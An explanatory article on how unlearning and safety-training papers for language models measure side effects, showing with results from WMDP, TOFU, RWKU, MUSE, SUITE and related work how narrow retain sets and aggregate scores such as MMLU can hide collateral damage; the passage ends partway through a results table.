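# Side-effect evaluation sets in AI safety interventions and the risk of selective outcome reporting

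## What are side-effect evaluation sets, and what is selective outcome reporting?

A side-effect evaluation set is a collection of test questions that researchers use to check what else changed in an AI model when they altered it to make it less dangerous. Such an alteration, called a *safety intervention*, may be safety training (teaching the model to refuse harmful requests), activation steering (pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs), an added filter on inputs or outputs, or *unlearning* (changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or abilities). For example, the developer of a language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text) might want to remove its knowledge of how to make viruses more infectious but keep the rest of its knowledge of biology.

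Selective outcome reporting is a term from medical research. An *outcome*, or endpoint, is a quantity that a study measures to judge an intervention, and the *primary outcome* is the one that the study's main claim is based on. Researchers report selectively when they use the results to decide which measured outcomes to publish or how prominently to present them. For example, a trial team might measure ten symptoms and publish only the three that improved.

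Papers on unlearning and safety training usually claim that a dangerous ability or behaviour went down and that everything else stayed the same. The evidence for the second claim is a handful of tests that the authors picked, which cover only a small part of what could have changed.

### A typical results table

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried to remove weapons-related knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a small open language model. These are some of their figures, as Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reprint them:

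| Model | WMDP-Bio (should fall) | WMDP-Cyber (should fall) | MMLU (should hold) | MT-Bench (should hold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, unaltered | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| After SSD, an older method | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| After RMU, the new method | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

The first three columns give the percentage of correct answers to four-choice questions, so blind guessing earns 25. MT-Bench is a score for conversation.

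The WMDP questions are a *forget set* because they represent what the model should lose. The model's score on them is also a *harm metric*, a measure of dangerous knowledge or harmful output that an intervention should usually lower. *Capability benchmarks* are standard tests of general ability, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Here MMLU is also the *evaluation retain set*, the questions researchers use after the intervention to check that the model kept its other abilities.

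SSD lowered the biology score by 13.5 points and MMLU by 17.4, a very poor trade-off. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text, lowered the biology score nearly to chance and MMLU by only one point. On these four columns, RMU appears to have almost no side effects. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this layout, comparing its own method with RMU on WMDP-Bio, WMDP-Cyber and MMLU, and Thaker and colleagues found the same forget-and-retain format in most of the unlearning papers they surveyed.

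A *side effect* is any change in the model other than the intended one, good or bad. *Collateral damage* is a harmful side effect, such as lost knowledge, broken output or weaker safety elsewhere. *Over-refusal* means refusing or failing to answer a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Outright refusals cannot appear in the MMLU column because Li and colleagues recorded whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, so every question gets an answer.

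### The training objective, and what λ trades off

Most unlearning methods train the model a little further, on an objective with two parts:

loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

*BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2025) calls this weighted sum the most popular formulation of the problem. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. The retain loss is typically −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct text in a *training retain set*. This set contains examples that researchers use during the intervention to preserve the model's other abilities. The retain loss is small when the model still does well on those examples.

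By contrast, the forget loss in its simplest version, gradient ascent, is log *p* for the material in the forget set, so it falls as the model gives the unwanted answer less probability. Because log *p* approaches minus infinity as *p* approaches zero, further training keeps lowering the loss long after the answer has gone, and can damage the rest of the model. The retain term is meant to counteract this.

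The number λ (α in some papers) sets how much weight damage outside the forget set gets relative to forgetting. At λ = 0, that damage isn't penalized. At a very large λ, the model hardly changes and keeps the dangerous knowledge. In between, the two terms conflict. Reisizadeh and colleagues tracked the direction in which each term pushed the model while it unlearned a set of news articles with λ = 1, and the two directions opposed each other for most of the run.

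Each value of λ yields a different model with its own pair of scores, and researchers have to pick one. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) searched four values for one family of models and five for another, and the choice made little difference for many of the models. But a table with one row per method shows only one point from such a search, so readers cannot tell how steep the trade-off was at nearby values of λ.

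### Two different things called a retain set

"Retain set" can mean the examples in the training objective or the questions used to test the model afterwards. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up as a retain set that both helps preserve performance and is used to assess it. If the same examples are used for both, the retain term trains the model to get exactly those examples right. Testing on them then shows that the training worked, but very little about the abilities the examples were supposed to represent.

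Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, measured how much the two readings can differ. They made a small Llama model unlearn the 1986 Challenger disaster with several methods, then scored retention on questions from the training retain set and on fresh questions about topics similarly close to the disaster, such as other space shuttles. With negative preference optimization (NPO), a common alternative to gradient ascent, the score on the training questions rose from 27.7% to 76.5%, while the score on the fresh questions fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. The same model therefore appears to have gained or lost knowledge of related topics depending on which score is reported.

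Keeping the two sets apart removes this illusion, but a larger difficulty remains. Peleg and colleagues point out that the forget set is finite, while the model should keep every fact outside it, and nobody can list all of those facts. An evaluation retain set is therefore always a small sample of those facts, and somebody has to decide which ones to include.

### The benchmarks

Four unlearning benchmarks come up again and again, and they make that decision differently.

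Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then trained models on all of them. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Retention questions cover the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. Questions about the remaining invented authors are used for both training and testing, though later work has sometimes held some back. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) keeps 400 items out of the unlearning process.

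WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the benchmark in the table above, consists of expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are proxies because they test knowledge adjacent to the most dangerous material, which Li and colleagues did not want to publish. They used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set during training, and relied mainly on MMLU to check what the model still knew afterward.

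*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of a model's existing knowledge about 200 real celebrities and provides no training text for either forgetting or retaining. Side effects should show up in its 11,379 "neighbour" questions, which cover people and things closely related to a target but not part of it. It also tests reasoning, truthfulness and fluency.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores six properties, including verbatim recall, privacy leakage and performance on material the model should retain, which for the books comes from a fan wiki. It keeps a separate retain set for training so that methods cannot optimise towards the test. The separation is not quite complete, because the rule for when to stop unlearning uses the score on the evaluation retain set. That score therefore helps to select the model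 it is then used to evaluate.

### The ideal comparison, and why it is rarely available

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the classical standard for an undamaged model, which is one retrained from scratch on the training data without the forget set. The unlearned model should be approximately indistinguishable from this retrained model, and collateral damage is the amount by which it scores worse on each test.

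The choice of reference model can change how results are interpreted. On the news articles, the retrained model of Lee and colleagues scored 33.1 on questions about the forget set and 55.0 on questions about the retain set. The score measures overlap with the right answer, out of 100. Plain gradient ascent scored 0 on both sets of questions, so it did not forget selectively. On the Harry Potter books, the retrained model scored 74.5 on the retain questions, while the original model scored 66.9. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so some of that gap may be noise. Still, a method that kept the score at 66.9 would seem harmless compared with the original model but would fall short of the retrained model, which is the ideal.

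This comparison is mostly impractical for large models. Retraining costs too much at billions or trillions of parameters, according to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), and the training data of most open models is not public. Jin and colleagues point out that even with the data, a single fact may have come from many documents, and finding them all is hopeless. When the target is an ability, such as helping with a cyberattack, there may be no definite list of documents to delete. TOFU and MUSE avoid these problems by adding the knowledge in a short extra round of training, which is easy to repeat without the forget set. WMDP and RWKU start from knowledge the model already had, and have no retrained reference.

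That leaves the unaltered model as the baseline, and somebody has to judge which losses matter. If a model that has unlearned bioweapons also gets worse at ordinary virology, that could count as collateral damage or as part of the intended effect. Yoon and colleagues observe that retain tests encode choices about what counts as utility and which trade-offs are acceptable. Researchers who propose a new method often make those choices themselves.

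### Three ways damage goes unreported

Sometimes a side effect goes unreported because nobody measured it. Such a blind spot can occur without any bad motive. The table at the start has no column for writing in French or for refusing to help with fraud, so it would not show damage to either. Researchers have found several blind spots by making small changes to the benchmarks' own questions.

An average can hide damage that was measured. An MMLU score pools 57 subjects, so a collapse in one of them barely moves the total. Li and colleagues found that their method kept overall MMLU accuracy but greatly reduced accuracy in virology and computer security. They reported the subject scores; the total alone would have shown almost none of this damage. The choice of average matters too. TOFU's utility score combines nine numbers between 0 and 1, and Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so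 that low scores would not disappear. If eight of the nine are 0.9 and one is 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.80, while the harmonic mean is 0.08.

Sometimes researchers measured the damage and then left the result out or played it down because of what it showed, and only these cases are selective outcome reporting in the strict sense.

These three problems require different evidence. Anyone with access to the altered model can find a blind spot by running a new test. Finding a side effect masked by an average requires the separate scores. Showing that somebody suppressed a result requires knowing what they measured, and the published paper is a poor source for that because a test that nobody ran and a test that somebody dropped are both absent from it. Finding severe damage that a paper didn't report is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone hid it.

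*Preregistration* would help: before they know the results, researchers publish a time-stamped statement of the outcomes they will measure and the analyses they will run. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews this plan and accepts the paper before any results exist. A plan can also include a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss that the researchers will accept, set before they see the data. Without one, they can decide after seeing the result how large a loss still counts as "stayed the same".

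The word "harm" causes confusion because medicine and AI safety use it differently. In medicine, "harms" are the side effects of a treatment, whereas in AI safety, harm is normally what an intervention is meant to reduce, so a falling harm score is a good result. The AI counterpart of a medical harm is collateral damage.

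## How does the choice of retain set decide which damage is seen?

When researchers pick the questions in an evaluation retain set, they also decide what counts as damage. The training retain set matters in a similar way, because the training objective does not directly protect knowledge outside it. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the retain set "thus defines the effective forget set."

### Seven retain sets for one model

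To find where the damage stops, Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, a dataset covering four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts that the model should forget, such as how many seconds after lift-off Challenger broke apart. A language model proposed the facts, and people reviewed them.

Most of the retention questions fall into 16 tiers, ordered by how close they are in meaning to the forgotten topic. Tier 0 covers other facts about the same subject, such as the year of the Challenger shuttle's first flight. The next tiers cover similar subjects, such as the shuttle Columbia and its disaster, and later tiers cover other accidents and space missions. Tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test, not in training.

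Three more groups of questions have little or nothing to do with the topic:

- Syntactic questions copy the form of a forgotten question but change the subject. One is about how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres.
- Lexical questions reuse a word from the topic in another sense, as in the depth of Challenger Deep, a point on the ocean floor.
- General-knowledge questions are about unrelated facts, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

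Peleg and colleagues wanted to know how much a coarser dataset would miss. For the Challenger experiment, they therefore trained Llama-3.2-3B on a cut-down version of their data that imitates an earlier dataset. It contained only direct questions about the disaster and retention questions on nearby topics. Then they tested the results with all of SUITE. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

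| Retention questions | Unaltered | GradDiff | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby topics (tiers 1–5), seen in training | 27.7 | 44.9 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| Nearby topics (tiers 1–5), new questions | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| The shuttle itself (tier 0) | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| More distant topics (tiers 6–15) | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| Syntactic lookalikes | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
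| Lexical lookalikes | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |

GradDiff adds the usual retain term to gradient ascent. Its score rose from 27.7 to 44.9 on the questions it had trained on, but fell from 36.0 to 13.6 on new questions about nearby topics and from 36 to 6 on syntactic lookalikes. One lookalike asked how long Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, which is similar in form to a question about the space disaster the model had unlearned.

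NPO lost 28 of 44 points on the shuttle itself but only one point on general knowledge, so it would seem harmless if judged on general knowledge alone.

RMU is the most awkward case for testing on new questions about nearby topics, because it did slightly better on those than the unaltered model but lost everything in tier 0 and 14 points on lexical lookalikes. Peleg and colleagues found that the capitalised word "Challenger" disrupted the RMU model wherever it appeared, while the lowercase "challenger" had no effect. When they asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the model repeated the word "Answer" over and over. Much of RMU's damage depended on a string of letters, so questions about other shuttles would not have found it, however many were asked.

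The best method also depends on the row. NPO does best on the questions seen in training and on the shuttle itself, while RMU does best on new questions about nearby topics. A researcher who picked the row after seeing the results could make a decent case for either method.

The tests and the model are both small. Every tier 0 score is a multiple of 4, which suggests 25 questions, so the fall from 44 to 0 is probably a difference of eleven answers. Gaps of two or three points in the table mean very little. Peleg and colleagues also propose their own unlearning method, JensUn++, which does well on their test, though it too scored 0 in tier 0 in this experiment. But the large falls are hard to dismiss, and they appear in several question groups at once.

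### How much of the damage came from the training data?

Peleg and colleagues then repeated the unlearning with SUITE's full training data, which includes tier 0 and the lookalikes. The unaltered model averaged 51.1% over all the retention questions. GradDiff scored 23.8% with the cut-down data, about 27 points below the unaltered model, and 45.2% with the full data, about 6 points below. Both runs used the same kind of training objective, so most of the original shortfall came from a gap in the training retain set rather than a flaw in the method.

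The other methods benefited less evenly. NPO improved at forgetting: the share of disaster facts that at least one question could still extract fell from 96% to 12%, while average retention slipped from 40.8% to 39.8%. RMU's retention rose from 46.9% to 49.8%, but every disaster fact remained extractable with either dataset. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters at least as much as the choice of method, which fits the GradDiff results very well but the RMU results poorly.

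The test questions come from the same scheme as the training questions, which probably inflates the improvement. A developer who used different schemes to protect and test the model might see a smaller improvement. Even with matching schemes, knowledge close to the target was still damaged. After GradDiff had removed all four topics one after another, the tier 0 score had fallen from 44.0% to 17.3%, while MMLU had fallen from 58.0% to 57.2%.

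### Forgotten and retained material in one prompt

In October 2024, Thaker and colleagues found a related weakness by making two small changes to existing benchmarks. Each question in those benchmarks belongs to either the forget set or the retain set, so a method can score well by recognizing forget-set questions and spoiling only those answers. Real prompts often contain both material to be forgotten and material to be retained.

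Their first change was to join two TOFU questions, one about an invented author the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. In their example, the first question asks for an author born in Astana and the second for an author born in Accra. A model retrained without the Astana author invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, as it should. A model trained with preference optimisation, which teaches it to prefer a refusal to the forgotten answer, refused the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and then corrupts them, let the whole prompt through, and the model answered both questions correctly, including the one it should have forgotten.

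Both methods had high retention scores when Thaker and colleagues asked the retained question alone. The scores dropped sharply on the full set of pairs, mostly because the models refused everything. Plain gradient ascent, usually the weak baseline, scored lower on the retained question alone, but its scores stayed stable on the full set of pairs.

In their second change, Thaker and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the text used for unlearning. They removed questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been right. The correct answer was still there and one of the wrong answers was now usually absurd, so the questions should have become easier, and for the unaltered model they generally did. But RMU's overall accuracy fell by 28%, to nearly the level of guessing, and a version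 of RMU with extra adversarial training did worse than guessing in every category they tested.

The experiment is convincing because the unaltered model's results rule out the new questions simply being harder. RMU's good score on ordinary MMLU was real, but it depended on the questions not containing words from the forget set.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built both changes into a benchmark called BLUR, which is unrelated to the optimisation paper of the same name. They wrote combined questions for TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and a Harry Potter dataset. A typical one asks what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and then about a kingdom in another fantasy series. Their retention score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the unaltered model's answer to the retained question still appears in the unlearned model's output.

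Unlearning methods typically scored lower on a retained question when it followed a forgotten one than when it stood alone. Gradient ascent fell from 0.31 to 0.14 on the Harry Potter dataset, and NPO fell from 0.19 to 0.05 on RWKU. Hu and colleagues describe the typical reduction on these two datasets as two- to threefold. On WMDP, all five methods in their table lost more than two thirds of their score. Simple gradient ascent often matched or beat newer methods.

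The size of these reductions is less certain than their direction. Every answer is scored against the unaltered model's answer to the single question, and the results do not include the unaltered model's own score on the combined questions. In one printed example, that model stated Euler's theorem differently when a norovirus question came first than when it was asked about the theorem alone, so it would have lost points too. Some of the two- to threefold drop must therefore come from combining the questions. Some of it is certainly damage, because the unlearned model in the same example produced a row of hash signs and nothing about Euler.

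The answer swap gave more mixed results. Hu and colleagues drew the replacement from a list of terms common in the forget data, and RMU's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%. Accuracy for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB (another unlearning method) changed by less than two points, mostly upwards. Hu and colleagues suspect that these methods make the forgotten terms so improbable that the model rejects the planted answer more easily. These methods had done badly on the combined questions, so a paper that used only the answer swap would have missed that damage. RMU's drop is also much smaller than the one Thaker and colleagues found, perhaps because "SARS-CoV-2" is an unusually strong trigger.

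In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the combined-question failures. They describe experiments on the model's internal activity after unlearning. Retained questions and questions the model had never seen still produced similar activity, while forgotten questions produced a distinct pattern. When the experimenters added a forgotten question to an ordinary prompt, the activity for the whole prompt moved toward that pattern and the answers got worse. On this account, the model still has the forgotten material but has learned to recognise it and fail when it appears, which also worsens its answers to the rest of the prompt.

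### Why damage concentrates near the forget set

A neural network turns each input into an internal representation, which is a long list of numbers, and similar inputs get similar lists. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) worked out what this implies for unlearning in a case simple enough to solve exactly.

In their simplest model, an input is a vector *x*, the model is a vector of weights θ, and the prediction is their product ⟨*x*, θ⟩. Gradient ascent on one forgotten example *x*<sub>f</sub> changes the weights by some multiple of that example, from θ to θ + *a* *x*<sub>f</sub>. The prediction for any retained example *x*<sub>q</sub> then shifts by *a*⟨*x*<sub>q</sub>, *x*<sub>f</sub>⟩. Dolgova and Stich compare the result with a model retrained without the forgotten example, and find that on average

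extra squared error on *x*<sub>q</sub> ≈ ⟨*x*<sub>q</sub>, *x*<sub>f</sub>⟩² × *c* × σ²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, and *c* depends on the forgotten example and on how long and how strongly the researcher runs the ascent, but not on *x*<sub>q</sub>. If all the vectors have length 1, a retained example with an overlap of 0.9 has 81 times as much extra error as one with an overlap of 0.1, so a retain set made of questions with little overlap would show almost none of the damage.

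Training on retained data does not fully solve the problem. Dolgova and Stich also analysed a method that trains on random labels for forgotten examples and correct labels for all retained ones. In the idealised limit, the model again agrees with the retrained model on every retained *training* example, but it can still be wrong on new inputs that overlap with the forgotten ones. GradDiff showed the same pattern in the Challenger experiment, with gains on the questions used in training and large losses on new, closely related ones.

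Their own experiments use image classifiers. When they removed the digit 9 from a model that reads handwritten digits, the digits with representations closest to 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a language model. Its answers to retained RWKU examples deteriorated more when the examples were closer to the forget set in representation space.

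Their results table also suggests how much general benchmarks miss. After unlearning with RULE, an earlier method based on reinforcement learning, Llama-3-8B's score on questions about the targets' neighbours fell from 87.6 to 61.4 in one configuration, while its MMLU score stayed at 63.3. When Xu and colleagues used nearby retained examples more often in training their own model, its neighbour score rose by about six points. The distances are available before unlearning starts, so they might also help predict where damage will occur.

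Evidence of this kind is mostly correlational, since nearby questions might differ from distant ones in other ways. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) compared forget and retain sets chosen to have low, medium or high overlap, and every algorithm did worse when the overlap was high. But these sets contained different data, so some may have been harder for reasons other than overlap.

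Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia. For a varying share of the training steps, biology articles could update only a small reserved part of the network. A larger share made the model's representations of biology more distinct from its other representations. They then applied unlearning to remove biology from all six models. At the same level of forgetting, the models with the most separation had about four times less damage to other knowledge under two methods, and 1.3 times less under a third, where the error ranges overlapped. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, were damaged more than the other subjects.

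This is the best causal evidence so far, but the models had only 254 million parameters and, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, the special training may have changed more than the separation.

Ren and colleagues point to sentence form as a cause of damage that overlap in meaning doesn't explain, such as worse performance on a question about Usain Bolt. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on every word of an example it is meant to forget, including harmless ones such as "Who is the author of". Retained examples with the same sentence structure counteract this on the harmless words, and in work that the survey describes, such examples preserved more of the model's usefulness. The cut-down Challenger data had no group of similarly structured questions to do this.

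### A worse model with a better MMLU score

In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the combined prompts to measure *forget-adjacent utility*, the model's accuracy on harmless questions when the prompt also contains something close to the forgotten material. They subtract this from the model's accuracy on the same kind of question asked normally. A large gap means the model is fragile near the boundary.

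In one test, a WMDP question comes before an MMLU question, and only the MMLU answer counts. The unaltered Zephyr-7B scored 58.1% on ordinary MMLU and 55.9% on this version. After RMU, it scored 56.5% and 29.5%. The damage also appears in ordinary text. When asked which pigment makes plants green, the RMU model answered "chlorophyll", but when a preface with terms such as "biosecurity" came before the question, it wrote "This is a saaaa".

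Ling and colleagues trace this to where unlearning sends the model's internal activity. RMU pushes the activity for hazardous text in a random direction, away from anything the later layers of the network can use. Their own method, RA², pulls it toward the nearest activity that retained text produces. They then tested this explanation by reversing the pull into a push and leaving the rest of the method in place:

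| Version of RA² | WMDP-Bio (should fall) | WMDP-Cyber (should fall) | MMLU (should hold) | MMLU after a WMDP question (should hold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward retained text | 29.3 | 27.3 | 56.6 | 43.0 |
| Push away from it | 29.5 | 26.3 | 57.1 | 24.0 |

The two versions are nearly tied on the first three columns, which most papers would report, and the push version is slightly ahead on two of them. On the fourth column, the push version scores below chance. A developer who tuned the method on WMDP and MMLU could easily have picked the worse model with no way of knowing it.

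RA²'s lead is more modest than this comparison suggests. Ling and colleagues designed both the method and part of the test suite, and RA² still lost about a quarter of the unaltered model's score on the mixed prompts. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, it scored 50.6% on those prompts, against 46.9% for the best competing method and 73.0% for the unaltered model. But the comparison between pull and push holds whether or not RA² is a good method, because two models with nearly equal MMLU scores differed by 19 points on harmless questions.

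### Some nearby knowledge ought to go

Some losses near the forget set may be necessary for forgetting, which is a serious objection to counting them all as damage, as we have so far. Suppose a model should forget who a child's father is. If it still retains who the child's mother is and whom she is married to, it can often work out the answer, so deleting only the target fact achieves very little.

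*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning *superficial* if a set of logical rules can still derive the target fact from what the model knows after unlearning, and *deep* if they can't. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) builds on this idea with a method that works backwards from the target to find the supporting facts it must remove. It criticises TOFU and MUSE for never checking whether the model can reconstruct what it has supposedly forgotten.

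The worry about indirect access is justified. In the Challenger experiment, direct questions extracted only 4% of the forgotten facts from the RMU model. When Peleg and colleagues added questions that identified the disaster by context, such as its date, the figure rose to 80%.

Researchers who agree on what happened to a model can therefore still disagree about whether it was good. *UIPE* (2025) found that gradient ascent on a target set also weakened related knowledge outside the set, and attributed this to the overlap between the two training directions, much as Dolgova and Stich do. Its method treats this spillover as helpful for forgetting and deliberately extends it. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), by contrast, treats losses on closely related examples as unintended and adds a second training stage to repair them.

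The objection is right about facts that support an inference to the target, but most of the neighbours that these tests found damaged don't support one. Knowing the year of the shuttle's first flight, Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres or the spelling of "Challenger" doesn't help anyone infer how many seconds the shuttle's last flight lasted. Similarly, an absurd wrong option in an algebra question gives no information about viruses.

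Where it does apply, it makes scoring harder. In the family example, deleting either the mother's identity or her marriage is enough. If only one of these facts is in the evaluation retain set, a method that deletes it will lose a point, while an equally successful method that deletes the other will not. A fair test would have to accept either deletion and penalise a method that removed both.

Dangerous abilities are harder still, because nobody has a list of rules that lead from ordinary virology to a weapon. Even a single question can be hard to classify. Hu and colleagues say it is unclear how a good unlearned model should answer when asked whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential bioweapon.

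### Who decides where the boundary lies?

Dolgova and Stich count a loss as collateral only if retraining would have avoided it, so nobody has to judge which neighbours deserve protection. This works for a classifier of handwritten digits, but it requires a retrained model for comparison, which is seldom available for large language models.

As a substitute, Ling and colleagues used two existing models, one trained on text from which its developers had filtered dual-use biology and one trained without the filter. They argue that an unlearned model should behave much like these two on harmless questions near the boundary. RA² came closest among the methods they compared. But they judged closeness from a two-dimensional map of answer probabilities, which can distort distances, so this is only weak support.

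Without a retrained model to compare against, someone has to choose what the unlearned model should retain. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an unlearning request as a list of seven items, including the target, the boundary, and the authority behind the request. On this view, the boundary should be set before unlearning begins. *DUET* (2026) calls deciding what to forget and what to retain a significant challenge, and notes that unlearning performs poorly on examples near an ambiguous boundary.

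In practice, there is rarely a customer to specify what a model should forget and what it should keep. Ren and colleagues found no commercial products that offer unlearning, and they could not say whether a future user should submit a concept or a set of documents. The people who build benchmarks therefore choose what the model should keep, and their choices differ. RWKU requires a model to keep its knowledge of a celebrity's neighbours. Thaker and colleagues object that this assumes a clean separation between target and neighbours, and note that no baseline method did well on both. For BLUR, Hu and colleagues considered the neighbours too closely connected to the targets to serve as a retain set, and had GPT-4o suggest unrelated subjects instead. Losing knowledge of a neighbour can therefore count as a failure in RWKU but go undetected in BLUR.

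TOFU's retained authors closely resemble the forgotten ones. Ren and colleagues call this unrealistic as training data, because a developer seldom knows in advance what someone will want removed and so can't prepare such a well-matched set. For SUITE, a language model generated the 16 tiers and people corrected them. Peleg and colleagues point out that another model might represent the same topics as closer together or further apart, and they do not rule out blind spots of their own.

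Whether a refusal counts as damage can also depend on the interests of the person judging it. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) gives the example of a model that unlearns Harry Potter and then also rejects questions about *Fantastic Beasts*, and classes this as over-refusal. A reader would agree, but a copyright holder who wanted Harry Potter removed might well want *Fantastic Beasts* removed too, since it has the same author and fictional world, and would count the same refusals as success.

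Ling and colleagues at least state their rule, which counts an answer as harmless if it neither conveys the forgotten knowledge nor helps anyone infer or retrieve it. The rule allows for the objection about supporting facts, and a reader can check individual test questions against it, although applying it to virology still requires judgement.

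## How much damage can one capability benchmark hide?

Few unlearning papers test as close to the forget set as the experiments above do. MMLU is a more common check. Thaker and colleagues name four papers that evaluated unlearning only on WMDP, whose retention questions come from MMLU.

A model can lose almost all its knowledge of one of MMLU's 57 subjects, or stop writing readable text, and still score far above chance, even though the benchmark has about 14,000 questions.

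### One subject in 57

RMU cost Zephyr-7B only one point on MMLU overall. Li and colleagues also give scores for the subjects closest to the forgotten material, and for two larger models:

| Model | All of MMLU | Virology | Computer security | College biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 68.1 → 63.2 |
| Yi-34B | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 88.9 → 84.0 |
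| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |

Zephyr's virology score fell to about what guessing would earn. Virology has 166 questions, so the model went from 87 correct answers to 43. The effect on the total is

change in total = change in subject × (questions in subject ÷ all questions)

= 26.5 × (166 ÷ 14,042) ≈ 0.3 points

If every subject counts equally, the effect is 26.5 ÷ 57, or about 0.5 points. If every question counts equally, a model that fell from a perfect virology score to guessing would lose only 0.9 points overall. Chance could explain a difference of a few points on a test of 166 questions, but not 26.

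The one-point drop in Zephyr's total amounts to about 140 questions. Virology accounts for 44 of them, computer security for 20 and college biology for 7. So about half of the loss came from three subjects that together make up less than 3% of the test.

The subject weights are also unrelated to what an unlearning researcher needs to know. Professional law has 1,534 questions, so a 26.5-point fall there would have lowered the total by 2.9 points. The MMLU total is therefore about nine times as sensitive to a fall in professional law as to the same fall in virology, even when the intervention is meant to remove knowledge of bioweapons.

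The full paper reports the virology result, but shorter versions do not. The abstract says RMU works while "maintaining general capabilities in areas such as biology and computer science", which is fair for college biology but not for virology. A public summary of an earlier version says the method left MMLU accuracy "nearly untouched". The same summary suggests giving approved users, such as virology researchers, access to the unrestricted model. That would help the people most affected by the loss, but someone has to check the subject scores to identify them.

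A total can also count intended losses as damage, because it doesn't separate the two. In a separate experiment with the earlier version of their method, Li and colleagues removed a model's knowledge of two law subjects that are part of MMLU. The total fell from 58.6% to 50.8%. Part of that fall was intended, but part came from jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep and which fell from 71.3% to 32.4%.

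### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

On MMLU, the evaluation software usually doesn't have the model write an answer. It records whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability. Suppose that B is correct, and that an undamaged model gives B a probability of 90% and the other letters 2% each. After a damaging intervention, the model gives meaningless fragments a total of 99.9%, B 0.04%, and the other letters 0.02% each. The software records B both times, so the MMLU score doesn't change, even though the damaged model would almost always start a written answer with a meaningless fragment.

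Longer answers are more sensitive still. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With a 5% chance, it does so less than 1% of the time. Real errors aren't independent and models sometimes recover from them, but this is roughly why a model can start failing at written solutions to mathematics problems long before it fails at four-option multiple-choice questions.

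Li and colleagues' results for older methods show that MMLU can be a poor guide to how well a model converses. LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, reduced Zephyr's MMLU score from 58.1% to 44.7%. Its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, fell from 7.33 to 1.00. SCRUB kept 51.2% on MMLU but scored only 1.43 on MT-Bench. Ranking the three methods by MMLU would put SSD last, at 40.7%, even though its MT-Bench score of 5.48 was by far the best.

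In October 2026, Ling and colleagues compared the two formats more directly. They took MMLU questions with some forget-related content inserted and scored them by letter. For 500 questions, they also had the models write out the answer, and measured its overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100. TruthfulQA, in the last column, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Every model here started as Zephyr-7B:

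| Model | MMLU (letter) | Altered MMLU (letter) | Altered MMLU (written, overlap) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 58.1 | 61.1 | 15.0 | 34.8 |
| GradDiff | 50.8 | 47.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
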